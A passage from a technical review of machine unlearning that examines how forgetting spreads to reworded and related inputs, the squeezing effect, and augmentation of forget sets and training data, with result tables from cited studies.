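If forgetting spread well by itself, robustness techniques would have little to add. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tested whether it does on 21 tasks with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, now an old model. They reduced every question to two options and first fine-tuned the model on up to 1,000 questions per task with their correct answers. They then fine-tuned it on the same questions with random answers, redrawn on every pass through the data so that the model could do no better than give each option half the probability. They tested the resulting model on unseen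 questions from the same task.

Their forget ratio compares accuracy on those new questions before and after forgetting:

$$\text{forget ratio} = \frac{a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{forgotten}}}{a_{\text{tuned}} - \frac{1}{2}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing. A final accuracy of 55% gives a ratio of 0.89 if the model started at 95%, but only 0.17 if it started at 56%.

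The table shows accuracy on new questions after forgetting, in percent, for seven of the tasks. Each run stopped once accuracy fell below 50%, so 50 is effectively the lowest possible score.

| Task | 100 forget examples | 1,000 forget examples |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (easier science questions) | 84 | 86 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 66 | 50 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 84 | 76 |
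| PIQA (physical common sense) | 71 | 69 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 77 | 50 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 57 | 50 |
| MultiNLI (the same kind of task) | 61 | 79 |

Forgetting spread completely on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas conclude that the number of examples is not the main explanation. That is fair for ARC Easy, but eight of the 19 tasks in this comparison reached 50% with 1,000 examples and none did with 100, so extra forget examples helped on some tasks.

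Difficulty did not predict which tasks resisted forgetting, as the two ARC rows show. Forgetting tended to spread further when the model had been less confident in its answers and when its hidden states for the task's questions were closer together. The link with hidden states fits Ren and Sutherland's formula, since training on one question should have more effect on questions that the model represents similarly. But the evidence is weak, because the paper's abstract and conclusion contradict each other about confidence, and neither confidence nor the closeness of hidden states predicted which individual questions the model would forget.

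One result seems to conflict with the idea that forgetting spreads outwards from the forget samples. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions accurately but began to guess when asked whether one sentence follows from another. How much performance dropped on a task depended mostly on the task itself, and much less on which task the random answers came from. Unlearning can therefore leave performance on similar samples intact while damaging it on distant ones, and an evaluation that covers only samples near the forget set would not detect this damage.

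Even where forgetting spread, it was shallow. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe worked about as well after forgetting as before.

These experiments removed skills, and another science question is a more distant neighbour than a rewording of the same question. Later work on facts tested closer neighbours and also found limited spread. In *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), existing methods did poorly on reworded questions and on questions that need one extra step of reasoning. On one dataset, the probability score for reworded samples differed from the reference model's by up to 43%. However, the word overlap between each method's outputs and the answers it was meant to forget stayed above 90% there, so there may have been very little forgetting to spread.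 *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* found that forgetting often spreads to closely related languages but can weaken substantially across scripts. How the model first learned the material also matters. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on several paraphrases of each fact made later unlearning more effective.

The evidence does not rule out that robustness techniques could help. It also suggests that human judgments of similarity are poor predictors of where forgetting will spread.

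### Gradient ascent has no fixed behaviour to spread

Smoothing can extend the behaviour learned in unlearning to nearby inputs only if that behaviour is stable. Random relabelling and RMU produce a stable behaviour, but gradient ascent only lowers the log-probability of the old answer, without limit.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof by Garg and colleagues that gradient ascent drives the scores inside a language model's feedforward layers towards infinity. It also cites Pang and colleagues, who measured a perplexity of about $10^{71}$ after gradient ascent on a Harry Potter benchmark. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens would score 50,000. The unlearned model therefore rated the text as far less likely than uniform guessing would, and as practically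 impossible, which no retrained reference would do.

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget data without limit, and adding noise or rewordings extends this to more inputs. The model will probably collapse sooner as a result, unless the retain loss or early stopping prevents it. NPO is safer to combine with noise or rewordings because its updates shrink as the model forgets, although, like gradient ascent, it specifies only what the model should not output.

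A definite target doesn't guarantee that forgetting will spread either. When Zhang, Choshen and Andreas repeated their experiment with every answer flipped to the wrong option, a very definite target, the same tasks resisted forgetting.

### The squeezing effect

A model's probabilities for all possible answers add up to one, so lowering one must raise others. Ren and Sutherland showed that the displaced probability goes mostly to whichever other answer was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

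The reason is easiest to see in a simplified model that can adjust each answer's raw score $z$ separately. One step of gradient ascent against answer $k$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_k = -\eta(1 - \pi_k), \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta\,\pi_j \quad \text{for every other answer } j$$

Each of the other answers gains in proportion to its current probability $\pi_j$, so the leading alternative gains most. Suppose that a question asks which language an author writes in. The model gives 60% to the exact answer in the forget set, 30% to a rewording of it and 10% to a wrong language. With $\eta = 1$, the probabilities develop as follows:

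| Steps | Exact answer | Rewording | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| 2 | 23% | 64% | 13% |
| 3 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

The exact answer has nearly gone after three steps, but the model still gives away the fact 90% of the time.

Ren and Sutherland proved the basic effect for a simple classifier. They also found that it tends to be worse when the suppressed answer was already unlikely. Gradient ascent creates this situation if it continues after the model has forgotten.

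In a real language model, a rewording has much in common with the exact answer, so lowering the exact answer's probability tends to lower the rewording's too. Squeezing raises the rewording's probability, and theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected alternative answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model before unlearning, sorted them by probability and tracked them as the model unlearned 10% of the fictional authors in TOFU. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most likely alternatives at first became more likely. Gradient ascent later degraded the whole model, while under NPO the alternatives stayed likely. A separate language model judged NPO's answers considerably closer in meaning to the original answers than the retrained reference's answers were.

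In one example, the model had to forget that an invented author writes in English. NPO cut the probability of the stored answer from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap between that answer and the model's reply fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But the reply, "She mainly writes in English," still stated the fact.

*ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar "probability seesaw" for single tokens. In Llama 2, which gave several tokens substantial probability, NPO made the second most likely token the most likely. Gemma had concentrated its probability on a single token, and suppressing that token spread the probability over random ones. The simplified formula predicts this difference, because no other score rises much when no other token has substantial probability.

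Shankar and colleagues treat squeezing as a mathematical consequence of softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. Under softmax, the probability that an answer loses must go to other answers, but not necessarily to rewordings of it. It can go to an answer such as "I don't know" if training makes that answer likely enough.

Robustness training over inputs does not address squeezing, which moves probability between answers to the same question, because it smooths the model's behaviour across different questions. If the model now answers the forget question with a rewording of the fact, smoothing would at best spread that rewording to neighbouring questions.

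Li, Wang and colleagues instead make the model suppress its own most likely answers along with the stored one. The stronger of their two versions samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. They compared it with NPO on three sizes of Llama. When they removed 5% or 10% of the authors, its forgetting score was at most 0.04 higher than NPO's, and its utility score was 0.01 to 0.13 higher. When they removed 1%, its forgetting score was 0.03 to 0.06 higher, but its utility score was slightly lower on the two larger models. These gains in forgetting are modest, though the score may understate them because it partly relies on the truth ratio, one of the automated measures that Li, Wang and colleagues consider misleading.

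### When a retained neighbour is close by

Even a perfectly chosen new behaviour can spread too far and cause over-forgetting. Shankar and colleagues cite one remedy, Forgetting-MarI, which compares next-token predictions with and without the forget data and tries to remove only what the forget data adds. A more common remedy is a retain loss, which preserves the model's behaviour on chosen samples but limits what smoothing can achieve near those samples.

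The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Put inputs on a line, with the forget sample at $x = 0$, a neighbour that the model should also forget at $x = 1$, and a retained neighbour at $x = 2$. Unlearning makes a change of $-1$ at the forget sample, and the change fades with distance $d$ as

$$k(d) = e^{-d^2/2s^2}$$

where a larger $s$ means wider smoothing. Without any protection, the effect has size $k(1)$ at the neighbour to forget and $k(2)$ at the retained neighbour.

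To protect the retained neighbour, add a second term of the same shape centred on it:

$$c(x) = -a\,k(x) + b\,k(x - 2)$$

The change must still be $-1$ at the forget sample and must now be zero at the retained neighbour. With $r = k(2)$, these two conditions are

$$-a + b\,r = -1, \qquad -a\,r + b = 0$$

They give $a = 1/(1 - r^2)$ and $b = r/(1 - r^2)$. At $x = 1$, which is equally far from both centres, the size of the effect is therefore

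$$|c(1)| = (a - b)\,k(1) = \frac{k(1)}{1 + k(2)}$$

| Width $s$ | At $x=1$, no protection | At $x=2$, no protection | At $x=1$, $x=2$ protected | At $x=-1$, $x=2$ protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1.08 |

Without protection, doubling the width $s$ from 1 to 2 raises the effect at $x = 1$ from 0.61 to 0.88 but also does heavy damage at $x = 2$. With protection, the same doubling raises the effect at $x = 1$ by only about 0.02. The effect there peaks at 0.57, when $s$ is about 1.35, then falls towards 0.5 as $s$ grows. Very wide smoothing makes the change almost a straight line between the two fixed values, so the point halfway between them is half forgotten.

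The effect keeps growing on the far side of the forget sample. It reaches 1.08 at $x = -1$, more than at the forget sample itself, so unlearning would damage a retained sample there unless the retain loss protected it as well. The two terms also oppose each other more strongly as the smoothing widens, with the forgetting term's size $a$ rising from 1.02 at $s = 1$ to 1.58 at $s = 2$ and 4.52 at $s = 4$.

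Real models have many more dimensions than a line, so a rewording may differ from the forget sample in ways unrelated to the retained neighbour. Protecting that neighbour would then interfere less with forgetting the rewording. This interference matters most when the inputs to forget lie between the forget samples and the material to keep, as moderately technical virology questions might lie between dangerous ones and textbook ones.

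An operator who knows that the model should forget the input at $x = 1$ can set the change there directly by adding that input to the forget set, instead of relying on smoothing. The smoothing can then stay narrow enough to spare the retained neighbour.

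## Adding similar, reworded or mixed samples to the forget set

Widening the forget set means adding neighbours of the forget samples to it before unlearning starts. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Decide from the terms of the request which kinds of neighbour the model should forget.
2. Find such neighbours in the training data, or generate them.
3. Discard any that carry material the model should keep, and hold some of the others back for testing.
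4. Add the rest to the forget set. If they came from the retain set, take them out of it, because otherwise the forget loss and the retain loss will work against each other on the same samples.
5. Run the base method with and without the additions, using the same number of updates.

### Choosing the extra samples

| Extra samples | Source | Effect on the retrained reference | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
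| Real similar samples | The retain set | It must train without them too | Deleting data that nobody asked to remove |
| Generated rewordings | A language model | None | Missing the phrasings that users will try |
| Blends | One forget sample and one retained sample | None | Damaging the retained half of the blend |

Generated rewordings and blends leave the reference unchanged because they were never in the training data.

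If every sample counts equally in the forget loss, adding neighbours reduces the original sample's weight. An original with $k$ neighbours has $1/(k+1)$ of the weight in its group, or about 9% with ten rewordings. Averaging the loss over the rewordings before adding it to the original's loss keeps the original's weight at half.

Two common ways to choose neighbours are to take every sample above a similarity threshold, which may yield none, or to take a fixed number of the closest samples, even if none of them is very similar to the forget sample. The choice of similarity measure also matters. When Xu and colleagues compared handwritten digits with their planted masked copies pixel by pixel, most of the cosine similarities were below 0.8, but features from an image-recognition network placed each digit and its copies close together. A strict pixel threshold could therefore have missed copies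 that a comparison of features would have found.

### Deleting the most similar training images

Xu and colleagues' remedy for image models uses real samples. They rank the images in the retain set by visual similarity to the target, measured with SSIM. They then delete the top few along with the target and retrain the model from scratch on what is left.

Xu and colleagues tried 0, 3, 5, 7 and 10 extra deletions per target on their digit and clothing datasets, where each target had five planted copies. With no extra deletions, the procedure is ordinary retraining. As the number rose, the closest image that the reconstruction attack could recover looked less like the target. At five, it differed clearly from the target, which they count as successful unlearning. On the clothing set, accuracy was 0.5% lower than after ordinary retraining.

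This widens the deletion to training data that nobody asked to remove, which isn't augmentation in the usual sense. Deleting the extra images was reasonable in the experiment because they were artificial copies of the target, but in a real collection they may be other people's photographs. A thousand deletion requests with five extra images each could remove up to 5,000 images outside the requests. An operator who deleted a fixed number of extra images per request would also delete ordinary images whenever a target had fewer copies than that number, as must have happened in the runs with seven and ten deletions.

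The result is also less informative than it looks, because the experiment used SSIM both to select the images to delete and to measure whether the deletion worked. Once every image above some level of similarity to the target is deleted, even a perfect reconstruction of a remaining training image must score below that level. The score would therefore tend to fall even if the deleted images were unrelated to the target and just happened to look similar. A fairer test would select images with one measure and evaluate the deletion with another.

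The loss of accuracy probably wouldn't be as small on other data either. Each class had only 50 images, so a target and its five copies made up 12% of a class, but the copies contained almost nothing new. Deleting five different images could reduce accuracy more. The accuracy figure also covers the whole task, so we can't tell from it whether the model got worse on images similar to the deleted ones.

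The experiment shows that a similarity search can find copies missing from a deletion list. The search is best used to suggest candidates, which someone then checks against the request before deleting them. SSIM compares images position by position, so it may miss a shifted or cropped copy.

### Blending forget samples with retained ones

Peng, Tang and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial Mixup Unlearning*, generate their extra samples with mixup, an augmentation technique that combines two training samples into one. In its ordinary form, mixup takes a weighted average of a forget image $x_f$ and a retained image $x_r$:

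$$x_m = \lambda x_f + (1-\lambda)x_r$$

The weight $\lambda$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 blends an airplane and a frog equally.

Mixing forget and retain samples is meant to prevent over-forgetting. For example, a classifier may need to forget cats but keep dogs. The retain loss protects the dogs in the training data, but forgetting and retention may both affect an unseen dog that looks a little like a cat. During unlearning, the model can train on blended cat and dog images as stand-ins for such dogs.

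The method, MixUnlearn, alternates between training the unlearner, which is the model that has to forget, and the generator, a small network that produces difficult blends of two images for the unlearner. The generator sets a separate weight for each element instead of averaging the images evenly, so one image can dominate in some places and the other elsewhere.

Let $d(a,b)$ be 1 minus the cosine similarity between two sets of class probabilities, $f(x_m)$ the unlearner's prediction for the blend, and $y_f$ and $y_r$ the labels of the two original images. For a single pair, the unlearner's loss on the blend reduces to

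$$L_{mix} = (1-\lambda)\,d\big(f(x_m),y_r\big) - \frac{\lambda}{\tau}\,d\big(f(x_m),y_f\big)$$

where $\tau$ controls the strength of the forgetting term. The loss is low when the prediction matches the retained label and differs from the forgotten one. For an even blend of an airplane and a frog with $\tau=1$, a confident prediction of "frog" gives a loss of −0.5 and a confident prediction of "airplane" gives +0.5.

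The generator minimises the same expression with the opposite sign and its own value of $\tau$. It therefore learns to produce blends that the unlearner still classifies as airplanes, and the unlearner then trains on them. A second loss serves the same purpose as $L_{mix}$, but for the real forget and retained images. Since $d$ can't exceed 1, neither loss can fall without limit the way the loss does in gradient ascent. When no labels are available, the method uses the original model's predictions instead, sharpened to favour the most likely class.

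#### Results on images

Peng and colleagues first removed one whole class from CIFAR-10. The table shows percentages on held-out test data, averaged over five runs. The attack is membership inference, and scores closer to the retrained reference's are better.

| Method | Accuracy on remaining classes | Accuracy on forgotten class | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 86.80 | 0 | 67.98 |
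| Guided loss-increasing | 84.82 | 47.28 | 73.03 |
| LAF+R | 87.20 | 0.20 | 56.89 |
| MixUnlearn | 87.10 | 0 | 68.30 |

Label-agnostic forgetting with repairing (LAF+R) alters the model's internal representations and then retrains it briefly. LAF+R did as well as MixUnlearn on accuracy but was much further from the reference on the attack.

Choi and colleagues proposed an earlier unlearning method that uses augmentation, guided loss-increasing augmentation (GLI), in 2024. As Peng and colleagues describe it, GLI adds noise to retained samples and trains the model on them to protect its general performance. It leaves the forget samples unaltered, so it was not designed to broaden what the model forgets. In Peng and colleagues' tests, GLI kept accuracy on the remaining classes fairly high, but the model still recognised almost half of the forgotten images. On handwritten digits, it recognised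 more than 99% of them. Peng and colleagues were promoting a rival method and tuned GLI themselves.

The second test removed 40% of the training images in five of CIFAR-10's ten classes. MixUnlearn came close to the retrained reference on forgetting, with 76.97% accuracy on the forget set against 77.85%. Its accuracy on the retained data was about two points lower, at 82.01% against 84.15%, and its accuracy on held-out test data was 85.99% against 86.99%.

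That close match on the forget set depends on tuning. The loss is lowest when the model gets every forget sample wrong, although the retrained reference model gets most of them right. MixUnlearn stops after a fixed 40 passes on CIFAR-10, and Peng and colleagues searched over several values for each of five settings. They acknowledge that there is no standard rule for when to stop unlearning. An operator without a retrained reference would find it hard to choose these settings.

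MixUnlearn was further from the reference on harder images. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on 40,000 ImageNet photographs and then removed 80% of the images in half of the 1,000 classes. After unlearning, the model classified 68.27% of the forget images correctly, compared with 58.63% for the reference. Retained accuracy was 92.89%, compared with 94.24% for the reference. When they instead removed 100 whole classes, MixUnlearn reduced accuracy on those classes to 1.51%, while GLI, LAF+R and two other approximate methods left it between 23% and 31%.

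#### What the blends contributed

Peng and colleagues also removed parts of the label-free version of MixUnlearn one at a time. This comparison matters most here because it shows what the blends add to an otherwise unchanged method. All the CIFAR-10 versions below reached 0% accuracy on the forgotten class in the first test, so the table omits that column.

| Version | Class removed: test accuracy on other classes | Class removed: attack success | Samples removed: retained accuracy | Samples removed: accuracy on forget set |
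|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 86.80 | 67.98 | 84.15 | 77.85 |
| Full MixUnlearn | 86.32 | 68.48 | 79.18 | 78.48 |
| Ordinary mixup, no generator | 85.42 | 65.15 | 78.86 | 78.57 |
| No blends | 82.15 | 61.30 | 78.65 | 80.57 |
| Blends only, no loss on real images | 29.30 | 58.42 | 19.92 | 0 |

When the model had to forget a whole class, blending samples raised accuracy on the other classes by 4.2 points, of which 3.3 came from ordinary mixup and 0.9 from the adversarial generator. On a dataset of house-number photographs, the generator added 0.7 points, less than the variation between runs. An operator who wants to try blending can therefore start with ordinary mixup and add the generator only if needed.

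Blends improved retained accuracy much less when the forget set consisted of individual samples. Full MixUnlearn scored 0.5 points higher than the version without blends, again within the variation between runs. But blends brought accuracy on the forget set about two points closer to the reference, and ordinary mixup achieved nearly all of that improvement.

The improvement also depends on which unlearning method the blends are added to. Peng and colleagues added ordinary mixup to LAF, which is LAF+R without the retraining step. When they removed a class, mixup raised accuracy on the remaining classes only from 82.01% to 82.34% on CIFAR-10, but from 84.89% to 88.74% on the house numbers. The attack score on the house numbers fell from 56.45 to 52.00, further from the reference's 59.63.

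These experiments support the idea that blending protects retained classes close to the forgotten one. In a plot of the model's internal features, birds, which lie close to airplanes, became more scattered when the model forgot airplanes without blends. The experiments provide little evidence about whether blending extends forgetting beyond the deleted images, because the model already failed on every unseen image of the forgotten class without blends, and Peng and colleagues didn't test altered copies of individually deleted images.

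### Replacing the forget text with a reworded version

The closest experiments on text replaced the forget samples instead of adding to them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, wanted to know whether unlearning still works when the operator has only an imperfect copy of the text to be forgotten. They altered the forget set in three ways:

- They masked a random share of the tokens, to imitate missing text.
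- They had the original model reword each passage while keeping its meaning.
- They had a model reword the passages with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-generated.

They ran RMU, which scrambles hidden states, on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The forget set was WMDP's biology text. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where lower is better, and on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, where higher is better.

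| Forget text | Biology questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.86 | 58.05 |
| Original | 32.29 | 56.92 |
| 30% of tokens masked | 33.82 | 56.32 |
| Reworded | 31.42 | 56.80 |
| Watermarked with KGW | 31.34 | 56.94 |
| Watermarked with SynthID | 32.21 | 56.84 |

The alterations barely weakened forgetting until Wang and colleagues masked more than about 30% of the tokens or made the watermark strong enough to spoil the text. With the strongest KGW setting, which produced repetitive and ungrammatical passages, accuracy on the biology questions was 37.64% after unlearning.

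The models also got nearly the same questions wrong. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of questions both missed by the number at least one missed. Each model that had unlearned an altered forget set had an overlap above 93% with the model that had unlearned the original text. Two models that each missed a random 68% of the questions would have an overlap of only about 52%. The high overlap suggests that the models lost the same knowledge, although it could also occur if the models were damaged and tended to pick the same answer letter.

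Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the technical terms that survive rewording. They had another language model pick out the words related to biology, chemistry and disease, and found that 94.5% of these overlapped between the original and reworded text. Unlearning on those words alone worked about as well as unlearning on whole passages. This makes sense for RMU, which can respond to a field's vocabulary independently of any particular statement. It also suggests that rewordings that keep all the technical terms would add little to such a forget set. Describing the same procedure in everyday language might add more, but these experiments did not test that.

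A second experiment tested whether a model that had unlearned only a reworded version of a text also forgot the original wording. Wang and colleagues used NPO to remove the Harry Potter books from another 7-billion-parameter model. They measured how well it reproduced the original text and how well it answered questions about the books and from the retain set. They also used a membership inference attack to compute a privacy score, which is ideally zero.

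| Forget text | Original text reproduced | Questions about the books | Retain-set questions | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.80 | 59.40 | 66.90 | −57.50 |
| Original | 0.00 | 1.18 | 57.19 | −42.07 |
| 30% masked | 0.05 | 0.33 | 55.31 | −49.36 |
| Reworded | 0.06 | 0.00 | 50.73 | −53.43 |

Unlearning a reworded version almost completely removed the model's ability to reproduce the original, so forgetting can spread between wordings, at least when the forget set covers whole books. Xu and colleagues found that forgetting spread much less for individual questions whose rewordings stayed in the training data.

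However, unlearning with the reworded text lowered the score on retain-set questions by 16 points, compared with about 10 for the original text. It also left the privacy score close to where it had been before unlearning. Even with the original text, Wang and colleagues' figures show only a modest improvement in privacy, though they describe leakage as strongly suppressed. A model may lose the content of a passage and still respond to its exact wording in a way that reveals the passage was in the training data. For a privacy request, rewordings should therefore be used only alongside the original samples.

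### Finding the text that supports the unwanted output

Many unlearning requests come without a list of samples to forget. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies requests to stop a model from reciting particular songs and books. The operator must choose the passages for the forget set, a step the paper calls forget set curation.

A forget set that contains only the work itself may miss parts of its text scattered across the training data. In one training corpus, five-word sequences from the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents, including program code and a food review, and together covered 94% of the lyrics. The overlapping text can also be older than the work. One recent song by The Weeknd overlapped with older material because it quotes a poem from 1910. These counts include only exact matches, so they miss paraphrases and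 translations.

Jha and colleagues built a benchmark, CleanSlate, from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. They split each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters. A window counts as extractable if the model, given the first 100 characters, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100. An unlearning request usually named 50 works, and the aim was to make their windows unextractable without affecting the other works.

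The experiment compared forget sets found by searching training corpora with one that contained the exact windows used in the evaluation. The exact set tests the upper limit, since a real operator wouldn't know the evaluation windows. The table shows averages over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Keyword search means BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query.

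| Forget set | Unlearning method | Reduction in extractable windows: requested works | Reduction: other works | Change on general benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Exact windows | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Exact windows | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
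| Exact windows | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

UNDIAL lowers the score of the unwanted token in a frozen copy of the model and trains the model to imitate the adjusted predictions. It worked well with the same search results that barely worked with SimNPO. How well a forget set works therefore depends on the unlearning method, and an operator who changes the method should test the choice of samples again.

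None of the combinations was selective. Methods that suppressed the requested works almost completely also suppressed most of the others. In the worst case, SimNPO made every window unextractable in Llama 3.1 8B, including about 11,000 from works outside the request, even though it used the exact windows. The model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks also fell by 38 points.

Questions about the content of the works are a better test of harmful over-forgetting than whether the model can still recite other songs, since a company worried about copyright may not mind losing that ability. With the exact windows, accuracy on these questions fell by an average of 2.6 points under UNDIAL and 9.6 points under SimNPO. So UNDIAL largely preserved what the models knew about the works while removing their ability to recite them.

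Some of the over-forgetting may come from the retain set, which held only encyclopedia text in every run, so nothing in the retain loss protected other lyrics. An obvious next experiment is to add songs that the model should keep, particularly for an operator who plans to widen the forget set and so put similar works at greater risk of being forgotten.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a forget set's content from that of its size, because the sets contained different numbers of windows and, with a fixed number of passes, a larger set meant more updates. Size may not always be decisive, since Jha and colleagues cite work by Pal and colleagues in which small subsets of standard forget sets performed as well as the full sets.

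Wang and colleagues replaced the original forget text with an altered version, and Jha and colleagues used either passages found by search or the exact text, so neither group tested adding rewordings to the original text. Xu and colleagues did add rewordings, but only together with noise.

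## Augmenting the original training data so that later unlearning works better

A developer can also prepare for deletion requests before any arrive, by augmenting the data used to train the original model. Xu and colleagues added rewordings during unlearning, when they already knew the forget set. Augmentation during the original training has to cover all of the data, because nobody knows yet which samples people will ask to remove. For images this adds little work, since most classifiers already train on cropped and flipped copies. But the developer can't change the augmentation later without retraining the model.

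The usual argument for augmenting the original training data is that it reduces memorisation. A model trained on a different crop of a photograph in every pass can't rely on the photograph's exact pixels. It should therefore depend less on any single photograph, so there should be less to remove when that photograph has to be unlearned.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measure memorisation with a score that compares models trained with and without a sample $i$:

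$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

If models recognise an ordinary photograph of a cat 100% of the time after training on it and 95% of the time without it, the score is 0.05. A cat mislabelled as a truck might score close to 1, because a model would almost never predict "truck" without training on that label. The second term describes the retrained reference when the request is to forget only sample $i$. A low score means the original model already behaves much like the reference on that sample, so unlearning it requires almost no change.

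### Stronger augmentation for image classifiers

Falcao and Cordeiro tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images but 100 classes instead of 10. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, for 200 passes through the data. They then used SalUn, random relabelling or fine-tuning to unlearn a random 10% or 50% of the training images in 10 passes. They ran each experiment five times.

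They compared seven augmentation settings. One used no augmentation, and another used random crops and flips, the standard choice in unlearning research. The other five combined crops and flips with one stronger technique:

- RandAugment applies a fixed number of random transformations at random strengths.
- AutoAugment follows a learned policy for choosing transformations.
- Random Erasing removes a random rectangle from the image.
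- TrivialAugment applies simple, cheap changes such as rotations and colour shifts.
- AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image.

Falcao and Cordeiro report that training without augmentation gave larger gaps from the retrained reference, and that TrivialAugment gave the best results overall. They give separate figures only for the standard setting and TrivialAugment. The pairs of numbers below are averages of the gaps they report on the usual four measures, in percentage points, with the standard setting first.

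| Data and share forgotten | Method | Average gap | Retained accuracy | Held-out test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | SalUn | 1.2 → 2.2 | 99.03 → 97.39 | 93.27 → 93.20 |
| | Random relabelling | 1.8 → 3.6 | 98.01 → 95.75 | 92.29 → 91.86 |
| | Fine-tuning | 3.4 → 2.2 | 99.58 → 98.87 | 93.51 → 93.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | SalUn | 2.9 → 2.9 | 95.71 → 93.91 | 90.31 → 90.01 |
| | Random relabelling | 3.0 → 4.2 | 94.27 → 92.25 | 89.31 → 88.64 |
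| | Fine-tuning | 5.8 → 3.5 | 99.79 → 99.12 | 93.46 → 93.66 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | SalUn | 19.2 → 7.8 | 99.05 → 96.81 | 67.51 → 71.73 |
| | Random relabelling | 22.7 → 11.5 | 98.98 → 95.93 | 67.15 → 70.79 |
| | Fine-tuning | 15.6 → 10.3 | 99.93 → 97.23 | 75.56 → 74.49 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | SalUn | 18.6 → 11.3 | 95.65 → 92.38 | 46.61 → 55.47 |
| | Random relabelling | 22.0 → 14.0 | 96.34 → 92.57 | 45.18 → 55.06 |
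| | Fine-tuning | 21.7 → 14.0 | 99.97 → 98.44 | 75.37 → 73.90 |

TrivialAugment brought every method closer to the reference on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it helped only fine-tuning and made random relabelling worse at both forget rates.

According to the paper's text, TrivialAugment reduced SalUn's gap on CIFAR-100 by 40.12% when a tenth of the data was forgotten and by 18.61% when half was. The separate gap figures imply reductions of 59% and 39%. At least one of the stated percentages looks like a mistake, since 18.61 is exactly SalUn's gap under the standard setting at the 50% forget rate.

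Retained accuracy fell in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.7 and 3.8 points. The retrained references still fit at least 99.9% of the retain set with TrivialAugment, so the technique doesn't prevent a model from fitting its training data. Ten passes are probably too few to repair the damage from unlearning when augmentation makes every image harder to fit. The average gap can hide this drop in retained accuracy. For SalUn on CIFAR-100 at 10%, the gap in retained accuracy rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points, while the other three gaps shrank.

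Accuracy on held-out test data improved most where unlearning had reduced it most. SalUn gained almost nine points on CIFAR-100 at the 50% rate but remained 15 points below the reference. Fine-tuning lost accuracy there, which isn't entirely bad. Its standard model scored 75% on the test images, compared with 67% for the reference, presumably because it still benefited from images it should have forgotten.

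#### What TrivialAugment changed

The methods missed the reference in opposite directions. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 with a tenth of the images forgotten, again listing the standard setting before TrivialAugment. The last column gives the attack score, which appears to be the share of forget images that the attack classifies as unseen. Zhao and colleagues define it this way, but Falcao and Cordeiro describe a low score as better protection.

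| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Forget images taken for unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 74.7 → 77.3 | 50.9 → 44.9 |
| SalUn | 44.8 → 72.6 | 90.0 → 63.1 |
| Random relabelling | 34.2 → 64.8 | 92.9 → 68.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.4 → 90.1 | 12.3 → 21.4 |

Without TrivialAugment, SalUn and random relabelling pushed accuracy on the forget images far below the reference, while fine-tuning forgot very little. TrivialAugment made the first two methods forget less and fine-tuning forget more. If low accuracy on the forget set were the only goal, augmentation would seem to have harmed SalUn.

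The reference was also trained with TrivialAugment, so the gap could shrink because the reference moved towards the unlearned model. This didn't happen for SalUn, whose gap with TrivialAugment was 7.8 points but would have been 5.0 against the reference from the standard setting. For fine-tuning, the gap was 10.3 points and would have been 11.9 against the standard reference, so the change in reference accounts for about 1.6 of the 5.3 points gained.

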